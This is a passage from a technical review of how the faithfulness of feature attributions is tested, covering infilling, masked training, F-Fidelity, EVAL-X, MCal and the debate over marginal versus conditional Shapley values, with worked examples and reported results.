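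The linear model from the baseline examples shows how this could favour some attributions. With weights (3, 1) and input (0.5, 2), the two features contribute 1.5 and 2 to the output. If the generator fills a removed feature with zero, keeping only feature 2 preserves more of the output. Now suppose the gradient term lowers each filled value by a tenth of its weight:

| Feature kept | Output with a fill of zero | Output after the gradient term |
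|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Feature 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The order reverses if the term lowers each filled value by $\lambda w_i$, because each removed feature then lowers the model's output by a further $\lambda w_i^2$. The test therefore favours attributions that keep the features with the steepest gradients, regardless of what those features contribute. In a real run, the diffusion model also moves the filled content back towards realistic images, which limits the effect by an unknown amount.

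One of Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggests that the gradient term has a large influence. They tracked how well the classifier's confidence reflected the share of pixels kept. This match stayed about the same while the diffusion model acted alone and improved sharply once the gradient term was added. The timing doesn't prove that the gradient term caused the improvement, because the last traces of noise also disappear during those steps.

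The published description leaves unclear which classifier supplies the gradient and when the gradient is applied. The derivation uses the classifier under test, but the experimental set-up lists a separate pretrained classifier for steering the diffusion. With a separate classifier, the filling would be less precisely adversarial to the tested model, but the score would depend on three models. The pseudocode also applies the gradient in the early steps rather than in the last 5%.

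A bias in FUD towards gradient-based attributions is therefore plausible but unproven. Simple gradient saliency ranked tenth on insertion and fifth under FUD, but insertion has biases of its own. The comparison omits occlusion and LIME, so it doesn't test whether FUD puts them at a disadvantage. Running FUD with and without the gradient term on the same attributions would show how much the ranking depends on that term.

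### Inpainting towards another class

Some tests have the generator deliberately add evidence for a different class, then check whether the prediction changes to that class. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) did this for text in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, where they trained an editor model to fill gaps so that a sentence would fit a requested label. The test masks the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest, and the editor fills them to fit the classifier's second choice of label. This repeats with another 10% masked each time until the prediction flips or half the tokens are masked. An attribution scores better if the prediction flips after fewer tokens are masked.

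The need for an editor depended on the model. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on film reviews, no more than 2.3% of the altered sentences were out-of-distribution, however the researchers removed tokens. For an instruction-tuned version without that training, 1% to 11% were out-of-distribution with editors, 20% to 81% with erased tokens and over 93% with mask tokens. On the fine-tuned model, with one of the editors, masking tokens in order of gradient size flipped predictions after 33.5% of tokens on average. The average was 45.7% with integrated gradients, slightly more than with a random order (44.6%).

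Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use the image generator Stable Diffusion in a similar way. They mask the top-ranked 10% to 50% of an image's patches and have Stable Diffusion fill them in, using the name of the classifier's second-ranked class as the prompt. An attribution scores only if the prediction changes to that class. They had to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion could not draw recognisably, which reduced ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 661 for the ResNet and 704 for the vision transformer.

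Cohen and colleagues judged the metric by how far it separated real attribution methods from random maps, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a ResNet, it scored 0.49, compared with 0.43 for blur and 0.26 for deleting pixels. On a vision transformer, it scored 0.57, slightly below blur at 0.59. On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first under the older tests, but Grad-CAM or a related method, FullGrad, ranked first under the new metric. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad, which highlights scattered pixels, had benefited from the damage the older tests do to an image.

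Part of the gap between the attribution methods and random maps comes from how the score is calculated. The score multiplies each success by a weight, which is computed by running the attribution method again on the inpainted image. The weight is the share of the new top-ranked pixels that lie in the inpainted area or were already top-ranked for the second class. A method that always returned the same map would get a weight of 1, whereas independent random maps would average about 0.19 at the 10% step. Without the weight, the methods' scores were closer together.

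The prediction may also change only because the masked region was large enough for the generator to add a new object. Cohen and colleagues mask at most 50% of the image because Stable Diffusion often adds an object when the mask is larger. Smaller masks could have the same problem, especially if they cover one compact region in the middle of the image.

Cohen and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of heatmaps, one rated better by the new metric and the other by an older test. In the great majority of 656 responses, people chose the heatmap that the new metric rated better. The paper describes this as a much higher correlation with human preference, but it reports shares of votes rather than a correlation coefficient, and the study included only images on which the tests disagreed.

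Human preference is also weak evidence of faithfulness, as the wolf classifier that relied on snow showed. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two directly for three language models on sentence pairs. For every model, the correlation between an attribution's overlap with human highlights and its success against random words was below 0.04 in absolute value.

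## Training or adjusting the model to handle masked inputs

In masked training, the tester keeps the grey patches or MASK tokens, instead of infilling them to suit the model, and trains the model on masked inputs until they are no longer unfamiliar. A deletion test should then mainly show the effect of the missing information, with less influence from the masks themselves.

### The training recipe

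Most versions follow roughly these steps:

1. Take a labelled training example and draw the share of its features to remove.
2. Choose that many features at random and remove them with the operator that the test will use.
3. Keep the original label, even if little of the input is left.
4. Train on whole examples as well, so that the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs.
5. Check accuracy on new inputs, both whole and masked, before running the deletion test.

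If $K$ is the random set of features that remain, training on the masked examples minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{K}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_K)\bigr]$$

A model that handled masked inputs perfectly would output $P(y \mid x_K)$, the probability of the label given the remaining features. For a film review with every word masked, the probability of a positive label would be the share of positive reviews in the training data, whereas an ordinary model's output may depend on its random seed.

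This result requires masks that do not depend on the content of the input. If they do, the model learns $P(y \mid x_K, K)$ instead, and the mask itself becomes a clue to the label. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, using L2X, a method that trains one network to select pixels and a second to classify the image from the selection. With only one pixel selected per handwritten digit, the second network still reached 96% accuracy, because the pixel's position encoded the digit. A model trained on masks from the attribution under test could learn the same kind of code, which would inflate the attribution's score. Masked training uses random masks to avoid this weakness, which retraining after removal has.

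The fractions of the input removed in training should also cover those removed in the test. Removing each feature with probability ½ is common, but for a text of 200 words this leaves between 86 and 114 words about 95% of the time. Training would then almost never include texts with only ten words left, which sufficiency tests often use. A model trained on inputs with scattered features removed at random may also perform poorly when one large block is removed.

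### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues call their version counterfactual training. They double each training batch by adding a copy of every text with all but a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens masked. Accuracy on whole texts fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, much less than the gain of up to 22.9 points on masked SNLI texts described earlier.

The training also changed the explanation scores. The table shows random search's comprehensiveness score and LIME's lead over integrated gradients on sufficiency, both in percentage points of the model's confidence.

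| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, standard model | Comprehensiveness, masked training | LIME's lead, standard model | LIME's lead, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 87.4 | 84.6 | 23.8 | 5.8 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 55.8 | 31.6 | 18.6 | 10.6 |
| Evidence Inference (medical texts) | 42.8 | 26.5 | 17.3 | 11.9 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 32.5 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
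| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 35.3 | 22.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the standard models' scores. They warn against preferring a standard model on the grounds that it seems easier to explain. LIME always scored higher than integrated gradients, but its lead shrank in every case, so comparing methods on standard models may exaggerate the differences between them.

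Another explanation for the lower scores is that masked training teaches a model to use whatever evidence remains. If two words support the same answer and one is missing, the model learns to rely on the other. Removing the top-ranked words then lowers its confidence less, even if the standard model's larger drop accurately measured that model's reliance on them. The experiment cannot show whether the scores fell because the model uses different evidence or because an artefact was removed.

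### Faithfulness measurable models

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune the model that people will use so that it can also be tested with masked inputs. They start from RoBERTa, which was originally trained on texts with some words masked. But that training masks only a small share of each text, and ordinary fine-tuning may make the model lose its ability to handle the MASK token. They therefore leave half of each fine-tuning batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they pick a random percentage between 0% and 100% and mask that percentage of the tokens at random.

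Across 16 datasets, training on both masked and whole texts did not reduce performance on whole texts, whereas training on masked texts alone did. The combined training took roughly twice as many passes through the data and sometimes failed on two synthetic reasoning tasks. When every token is masked, a model can do little better than guess the most common label. The models trained with masking did as well as that guess, but ordinary fine-tuned models did worse, which is clear evidence that their answers to fully masked texts were arbitrary.

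Madsen and colleagues also checked whether masks chosen by an attribution were as familiar to the model as random ones. For each attribution method, they compared the model's internal activations on the masked test texts with its activations on randomly masked validation texts. A statistical test gave the probability of differences at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. After masked fine-tuning, the test rarely flagged the texts as out-of-distribution. Many studies leave out this useful check, though it can fail to detect a real difference.

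To measure faithfulness, they masked the top-ranked tokens in small batches, such as 10% at a time, and recomputed the attribution after each batch. The table shows the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage, where higher means more faithful. Unlike absolute scores, signed scores separate words that support the prediction from words that count against it.

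| Attribution | Film reviews (SST-2) | Synthetic reasoning task (bAbI-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search for the best order | 56.4 | 41.1 |

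Madsen and colleagues conclude that methods that mask words are consistently the most faithful, because the model now supports masking. But those methods remove words the same way the test does, and one of them, beam search, optimises the test score directly. Masked training makes the inputs familiar to the model, but it doesn't remove this advantage. Results also depend heavily on whether the scores keep their sign. On film reviews, signed leave-one-out beat the absolute version by 35 points, partly because removing only the words that support a prediction can push the model towards the opposite label.

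Madsen and colleagues did not compare masked training with ordinary fine-tuning, because they consider the test invalid on a model that has not learned to handle masks. Their results therefore do not show how much masked training improved the attributions' faithfulness.

### F-Fidelity and small removals

A tester who cannot change the original model can fine-tune a copy. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a copy on inputs missing up to a fraction $\beta$ of their features (10% by default). They compute the attribution on the original model and run the removal test on the copy.

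The test never removes a larger share than the copy saw in training. Suppose an input has 1,000 features and the attribution marks 300 as important. The tester would normally remove a random half of them, or 150, but the cap reduces this to 100. If $n$ is the number of features, $s$ the number marked as important and $\alpha$ the share of them that the tester wants to remove, the share actually removed is

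$$\alpha^{+} = \min\Bigl(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\Bigr)$$

The tester repeats this with 50 random draws and averages the fall in accuracy. A matching test removes features outside the marked set, under the same cap.

The table shows the accuracy of some of the original models and their copies, in per cent.

| Model and data | Original, whole inputs | Original, 10% removed | Copy, whole inputs | Copy, 10% removed |
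|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, small photographs | 73.2 | 41.8 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Vision transformer, small photographs | 50.3 | 39.9 | 46.9 | 47.3 |
| Convolutional network, boiler sensors | 82.2 | 57.9 | 86.4 | 63.9 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 80.9 | 73.3 | 80.7 | 78.9 |

In the first row, zeroing a tenth of the pixels lowered the original ResNet's accuracy by 31 points but barely changed its copy's, so nearly all of the original's loss came from its response to the zeros. The sensor network still lost 22 points after fine-tuning. Either the missing readings held information that the network could not recover, or the fine-tuning had not taught it to handle gaps.

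To check the test itself, Zheng and colleagues replaced growing shares of an attribution with noise, which gave them a series of attributions in a known order from best to worst. They then measured how well each test recovered that order, on a scale from −1 (exactly backwards) to 1 (perfect). The table shows results for ResNets when the tests removed the top-ranked pixels.

| Test | Small photographs, SmoothGrad variant | Small photographs, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad variant | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
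|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Retraining after removal | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| Partial random removal, no fine-tuning | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ordinary test sometimes scored noise higher than a real heatmap. F-Fidelity did best overall, but the third row matches its perfect score in three of the four columns while using the original model. Much of the gain therefore comes from removing fewer pixels at once. On text, the ordinary test was already almost perfect, and Zheng and colleagues recommend simpler tests for models that handle missing inputs well.

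Because of the cap, the test cannot show what happens when most of the important features are gone. If 300 pixels carry the same evidence, removing 100 of them may have no effect, as with the redundant inputs in the deletion-curve examples. But the cap can help estimate how many features matter. Once the marked set grows to include unimportant features, some of the same number of removals fall on those features, and the score drops. In pictures of digits, the score began to fall when the marked set was roughly the size of the digit.

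*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) removes only one of an image's 16 patches. During fine-tuning, half the images are whole and half have one random patch missing, so the model trains on exactly the kinds of input used in the test. This nearly removes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but removing one patch at a time still misses features that can substitute for each other.

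### A separate evaluator

Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X, the test for coded selections mentioned earlier, trains a separate evaluator to predict the true label from inputs in which each feature is missing with probability ½. The tester then measures the evaluator's accuracy when it is given only the features that an attribution selected. The same evaluator works for every attribution method, and the tester doesn't need the original model's weights.

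The single-pixel attribution should fail this test, because the evaluator never learned to connect the position of a pixel with a digit. But the test does not detect every code. In one of their two coding schemes, Hsia and colleagues selected ten words from each film review based on how strongly each word was associated with the model's predicted label, using no other information about how the model worked. The evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy on these selections, which was above the cut-off, so the test missed the code.

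Hase and colleagues make the more basic objection that the evaluator did not make the predictions people want explained. If the original model does not use a word but the evaluator does, an attribution that selects the word will get a good score.

### MCal

MCal, the method of Sridhar and colleagues, changes only the model's outputs. A classifier with $m$ classes produces a list $z$ of $m$ class scores, or logits. MCal leaves the network frozen and replaces $z$ with

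$$R_\theta(z) = Wz + b$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ constants. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a constant. It has $m^2 + m$ parameters, so a classifier with two classes needs only six. To fit them, the tester runs the model on each input $x$ and on a masked copy $x'$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\,\text{CrossEntropy}\bigl[R_\theta(f(x')),\ \text{Class}(f(x))\bigr]$$

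The target is the model's own prediction on the whole input, even if that prediction is wrong.

This loss is convex, which means that it has no local minimum that is worse than the best one. If $u = Wz + b$ are the corrected logits and $c$ is the target class, the loss for one example is

$$-u_c + \log \sum_j e^{u_j}$$

The first term is linear in $u$ and the second is a standard convex function. For a fixed input, $u$ is an affine function of the entries of $W$ and $b$, so the loss is convex in them too. Averaging over examples keeps it convex.

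Sridhar and colleagues take this as a guarantee that training converges to an optimal correction. The guarantee fails when no features are missing. The target is then the class with the largest logit, and scaling up the logits always reduces the loss, so no finite optimum exists. Convexity also shows only that the result is the best affine correction, which may not be good enough.

In a two-class example, suppose masking lowers the log-odds of "tumor" by 2 in every scan. A masked scan with log-odds of −1 has a 27% probability of "tumor", and adding 2 restores it to 73%. But if masking the corners lowers the log-odds by 3 and masking the centre lowers them by 1, no single constant corrects both. MCal takes only the logits as input, so it adjusts two masked scans with the same logits identically, whichever regions are missing. Fitting a separate map for each masking rate, as Sridhar and colleagues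 recommend, helps account for the number of missing features but not their location.

The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets, using a vision transformer for scans and tissue images, a Llama model for exam questions and XGBoost for tables. MCal reduced missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.009 on one of the three image datasets and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one of the three tabular datasets. Retraining the models on masked inputs left a bias of between 0.0007 and 0.027 on the image datasets and about 0.006 on each tabular dataset. Retraining did better on brain scans, but MCal often matched or beat it with a small fraction of the computation. Accuracy did not fall on whole inputs and improved on masked ones.

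These results support the claim that much of the bias is a simple shift in the outputs, but the measure favours MCal. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{softmax}(R_\theta(f(x')))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Class}(f(x))\bigr]$$

The average corrected probability of each class on masked inputs therefore equals that class's share of the predictions on whole inputs. Missingness bias compares almost the same quantities, but counts predicted classes instead of averaging probabilities. MCal thus trains almost directly for low missingness bias, though it does not guarantee it.

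The evidence about explanations has a similar problem. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP had better sufficiency scores after MCal's correction. But MCal is trained to make masked inputs keep the original prediction, and this improves sufficiency, so even a random attribution might have improved. The improvement in accuracy is stronger evidence because accuracy depends on the true labels.

### Masked contexts in pretraining

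Language models can also be trained with masks from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, to restore hidden tokens. They drew a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each block of text and replaced tokens with MASK at that rate. The main training run covered 1.2 trillion tokens, so a missing word is a routine input for the model. On average, it scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, although its training also included other constraints meant to make it interpretable.

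The paper defines a faithful attribution by two conditions, for a stated set of interventions such as replacing tokens with MASK:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, to within a tolerance $\xi$. If $\hat\Delta$ is the predicted change and $\Delta$ the actual one, then $|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$.
- **Validity:** the model's training included, or explicitly prepared it for, the altered inputs that the interventions produce.

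Agreement resembles infidelity, but it limits the error on every intervention rather than the average error. Agreement does not depend on whether the removal is valid, or the reverse. In the earlier four-input model, training on masked inputs could make the removal of $c$ valid, but the Shapley value of $c$ would still differ from the actual change by 0.1. An attribution can also perfectly predict how black patches change a model's output, even if the training data contained no such patches.

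Separating the conditions is useful because the tester must then say which alterations the model has learned to handle. But validity concerns what was in the training data, and a model can lose much of its accuracy on inputs with gaps even after training on such inputs, as the boiler-sensor network did. A tester should therefore also check performance on masked inputs.

Steerling-8B's input attributions do not clearly meet the validity condition. They use integrated gradients with MASK as the baseline, moving gradually from the internal representation of MASK to that of the real word. Training replaces whole tokens, so the model was trained on both ends of this path but not on the mixtures in between, although Madsen, Ismail and colleagues describe the whole path as made up of states from training. Replacing a word with MASK outright and recording the change fits the condition better.

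### Whether the test still concerns the original model

The main objection to all these remedies is that the model being tested is no longer the one people wanted explained. Hase and colleagues answered the usual objection by arguing that a model trained on masked inputs would be a different model, but the same is true of a model trained with their own remedy. The remedies differ in how far they depart from the original model.

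| Approach | Model that the attribution describes | Model that the test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual training, faithfulness measurable models | The masked-trained model | The same model |
| F-Fidelity | The original | A fine-tuned copy |
| EVAL-X | The original | A separate evaluator |
| MCal | The original network with corrected outputs | The same network and correction |

One reply is to deploy the model trained on masked inputs. Madsen and colleagues require this, and Hase and colleagues also compute their explanations on the model they test. The objection then disappears, because the attribution, the test and the real decisions all concern the same model. This approach usually lowers accuracy slightly or requires some extra training, and the developer has to choose it in advance. Someone investigating why an existing model rejected a loan application last year learns little from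 a replacement, and a customer who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot retrain it.

Another reply is to check that the copy and the original make the same predictions. This can expose a bad copy, but it cannot establish that a copy is good enough. Suppose a review contains both "superb" and "loved", and the original model relies only on "superb". After masked training, the copy can use either word:

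| Text | Original's probability of "positive" | Copy's probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Without "superb" | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Without "loved" | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The two models agree on the whole review, and could agree on every other whole review too. An attribution that gives all the credit to "superb" is correct for the original, but a test on the copy would score the two words as equally important. Comparing the models' predictions on masked reviews also doesn't show whether the copy relies on the same words as the original, because the two are supposed to differ on masked reviews.

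In F-Fidelity's experiments, agreement between the two models fell as $\beta$ rose, so preparing the copy for larger removals also made it less like the original. Zheng and colleagues found that a moderate value such as 10% gave a reasonable balance. They also report that Grad-CAM highlighted similar regions for both models in example images. This is more relevant evidence than matching predictions, but a visual comparison of coarse heatmaps could miss a difference like the one between "superb" and "loved". For F-Fidelity, this reply is reasonable when the removals are small and the copy's attributions closely match the original's. It can't be used to defend EVAL-X, because EVAL-X's evaluator was never meant to copy the original.

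The third reply, correcting only the outputs, changes the original model least. MCal leaves every internal computation unchanged, and a tester can apply the correction to masked inputs alone, which keeps the predictions on whole inputs the same. This correction may be enough if masking shifts all the outputs in the same way, but it cannot undo the damage if masking different regions disrupts the network's internal processing in different ways. Masked training can repair more of that damage, but only by changing how the network processes its inputs.

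## Explaining the model or explaining the data

Infilling and masked training are both meant to avoid testing the model on inputs unlike its training data. Some researchers reject that aim because only unrealistic inputs can separate features that always occur together in the data. The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation should describe how the model computes its output from its inputs or what information those inputs contain about the outcome.

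### Two versions of the value function

Shapley values are averages of differences in the value function $v$, the model's expected output when only the features in a set $S$ are known. Blücher and colleagues express each point on the deletion curve as the value of $v$ for the remaining features. Choosing a removal operator for a deletion test therefore means choosing a value function.

Let $x_S$ be the values the tester keeps, $\bar S$ the set of removed features and $X$ a random example from the data. The two main versions are

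$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

In marginal removal, the tester replaces the removed features with their values from a random row of the data, even if those values clash with the ones that remain. In conditional removal, the tester uses only rows that agree with the remaining values. The two methods give the same results if the features are independent, but generally differ otherwise. Replacing the removed features with a fixed baseline, such as black pixels, also ignores the remaining features.

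### A feature and its copy

Take the model $f(a, b) = a$ and data in which $a$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $b$ is always a copy of $a$. The input is (1, 1).

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0.5 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Marginal removal replaces $a$ with a random value, while conditional removal infers from $b = 1$ that $a$ must be 1 too. The Shapley value of $b$ is

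$$\phi_b = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{b\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\})\bigr]$$

This gives 0 under marginal removal and 0.25 under conditional removal. The corresponding values for $a$ are 0.5 and 0.25.

In a deletion test, marginal removal of $a$ lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.5, while conditional removal leaves it at 1. With marginal removal, ranking $a$ first scores 0.67, which is better than the 0.83 for ranking $b$ first. With conditional removal, both rankings score 0.83, so the test cannot distinguish the feature the model uses from the one it ignores.

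### The case for marginal removal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to argue for marginal removal. They distinguish the properties of an object in the world from the numbers that someone enters into the model. The properties may cause one another in unknown ways, but the entered numbers certainly cause the output. To measure the effect of some entries, the tester should set them and leave the others alone, as in an experiment. Causal inference writes this intervention as $do(X_S = x_S)$, and for the model's entries it gives

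$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why researchers also call this function interventional. Conditioning on an observed value mixes that entry's effect with the effects of other entries that usually accompany it.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but used marginal expectations as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal expectations are the correct choice, and warn other researchers against replacing them with closer approximations of the conditional ones.

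Their numerical evidence is weaker than this argument. They compared both versions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion data, and took $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$ as the correct score for a feature with weight $w_i$. Marginal Shapley values had smaller errors, but that correct score is itself the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the comparison could only favour marginal removal.

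In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that conditional removal gives credit to features the model does not use. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values gave the other seven non-zero scores. In a fairness review, such a score could lead someone to believe that a model uses a feature its developers excluded.

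Sundararajan and Najmi also found a problem with estimating the conditional version directly from the training data. If every measurement of a patient is unique, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that patient in the data, so all the features get equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would therefore give sex and body mass index (BMI) identical scores. Smoothing reduces this problem, but they found no clear rule for how much to use. The credit for unused features, however, would remain even if the tester knew the distribution perfectly.

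Their alternative is to compute Shapley values with one fixed baseline input. They prove that this is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms, including the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. The baseline can also be chosen to suit the purpose of the explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the applicant's own age, so that the scores cover only things the applicant can change. They acknowledge that their method is likely to create unrealistic inputs, such as images that mix black pixels with real ones.

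### The case for staying close to the data

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object mainly to those unrealistic inputs. The data manifold is the region of the input space that real data occupies. Marginal removal evaluates the model outside this region, where it may behave erratically, and Frye and colleagues consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal removal.

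They also argue that two models which behave identically on all real data should have the same explanation. In the copied-feature example, the models $a$, $b$ and $2a - b$ give the same output whenever $a = b$, so no training data could favour one over another. Their marginal Shapley values at (1, 1) nevertheless differ:

| Model | Marginal scores for a and b | Conditional scores for a and b |
|---|---|---|
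| $a$ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $b$ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $2a - b$ | 1 and −0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

This supports Hase and colleagues' argument that scores from unfamiliar inputs can depend on the random seed. If the seed determines which of the three functions a network learns, it also determines the marginal explanation. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the functions do differ, and that the difference would matter if someone entered $b$ incorrectly.

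Frye and colleagues tested a similar case with census data on about 49,000 people. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The original and fine-tuned networks made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The marginal Shapley value for sex was zero in the fine-tuned network, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

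They conclude that marginal removal can hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature, which a dishonest developer could exploit. The zero is correct for the entry for sex itself, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether predictions still differed between men and women. A high conditional score does not show whether the model reconstructs a person's sex or uses another feature that happens to be correlated with it.

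Their experiment on outlier detection is harder for supporters of marginal removal to dismiss. Every data point had 20 features, which were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. With marginal removal, a quarter of explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The error rate was far lower with conditional removal. Marginal removal mixed readings from points with different hidden values, which created new outliers that the detector responded to.

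For a perfect model, conditional removal leads away from the particular model altogether. If the model outputs the true probability of each label $y$, then

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = P(y \mid x_S)$$

so the explanation describes only how informative the features are about the label. Frye and colleagues checked this on a survey of drug use, with ten yes-or-no features and a random forest that predicted whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the single forest.

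Remove and retrain (ROAR) and masked training, two of the remedies for unfamiliar inputs, both produce models that predict the label from the remaining features. They therefore move a deletion test towards explaining the data, although researchers often use them to find out what the model relies on.

### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to understand a particular model needs marginal removal, while someone using a model to learn about the world may be better served by conditional removal. They consider the first purpose more common in explainable AI.

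Their example of the first is a bank that rejects a loan application. They trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with the average, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

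This is a deletion test with the mean as its baseline. Because the log-odds are linear in the features, setting a feature to its mean lowers them by exactly its marginal Shapley value, so the marginal ranking must be the best possible on this test. The example illustrates what the marginal version is good for, but it does not show that applicants could make these changes or that making them would reduce their real risk of default.

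The second example is about finding genes that affect how leukaemia cells respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes affected it. They fitted a Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they also attributed importance to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped.

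Changing the model brought much the same benefit as using conditional Shapley values. When Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, marginal Shapley values also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the estimates needed for the conditional values took six hours. A biologist looking for these genes may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation. Correlation alone also cannot distinguish a gene that affects the response from one that only varies with it.

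Chen and colleagues see a possible use for the credit that Sundararajan and Najmi criticised. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model did not use BMI, but when they included BMI in the explanation, it received a conditional score and the other features' scores fell. Such a score could reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis could too.

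Marginal removal suits the purpose of deletion tests better, because faithfulness concerns what the model's output depends on. But it also creates the unrealistic feature combinations that the out-of-distribution objection is about. When $b$ is a perfect copy of $a$, this conflict is unavoidable, because realistic inputs never change $a$ without $b$, so a test limited to them cannot show which one the model uses. When the features are only partly correlated, some realistic inputs do separate them, and the conflict is less severe.

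### Features that help without being informative

A model can also need a feature that has no statistical relation to the target. In the earlier example with $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, the best model, $x_1 - x_2$, uses $x_2$ only to cancel the noise $\eta$ and recover the target $z$. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally changes with age, so a model may need a patient's age to distinguish unusual readings from normal ones.

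Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what various methods do in a more general version. The target is −1 or 1 with equal chance, and $x_1$ is the target plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. The suppressor $x_2$ is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$, and $c$ is the correlation between the two noises. The best linear classifier has the weights

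$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\frac{\alpha c s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \Bigl(1 + \frac{c^2 s_1^2}{s_2^2}\Bigr)^{-1/2}$$

Pixel flipping is represented here by setting one weight to zero and measuring the rise in the squared error. For the suppressor, the rise is $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, which is positive whenever the noises are correlated. With $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, pixel flipping scores the informative feature at 1.02 and the suppressor at 0.25.

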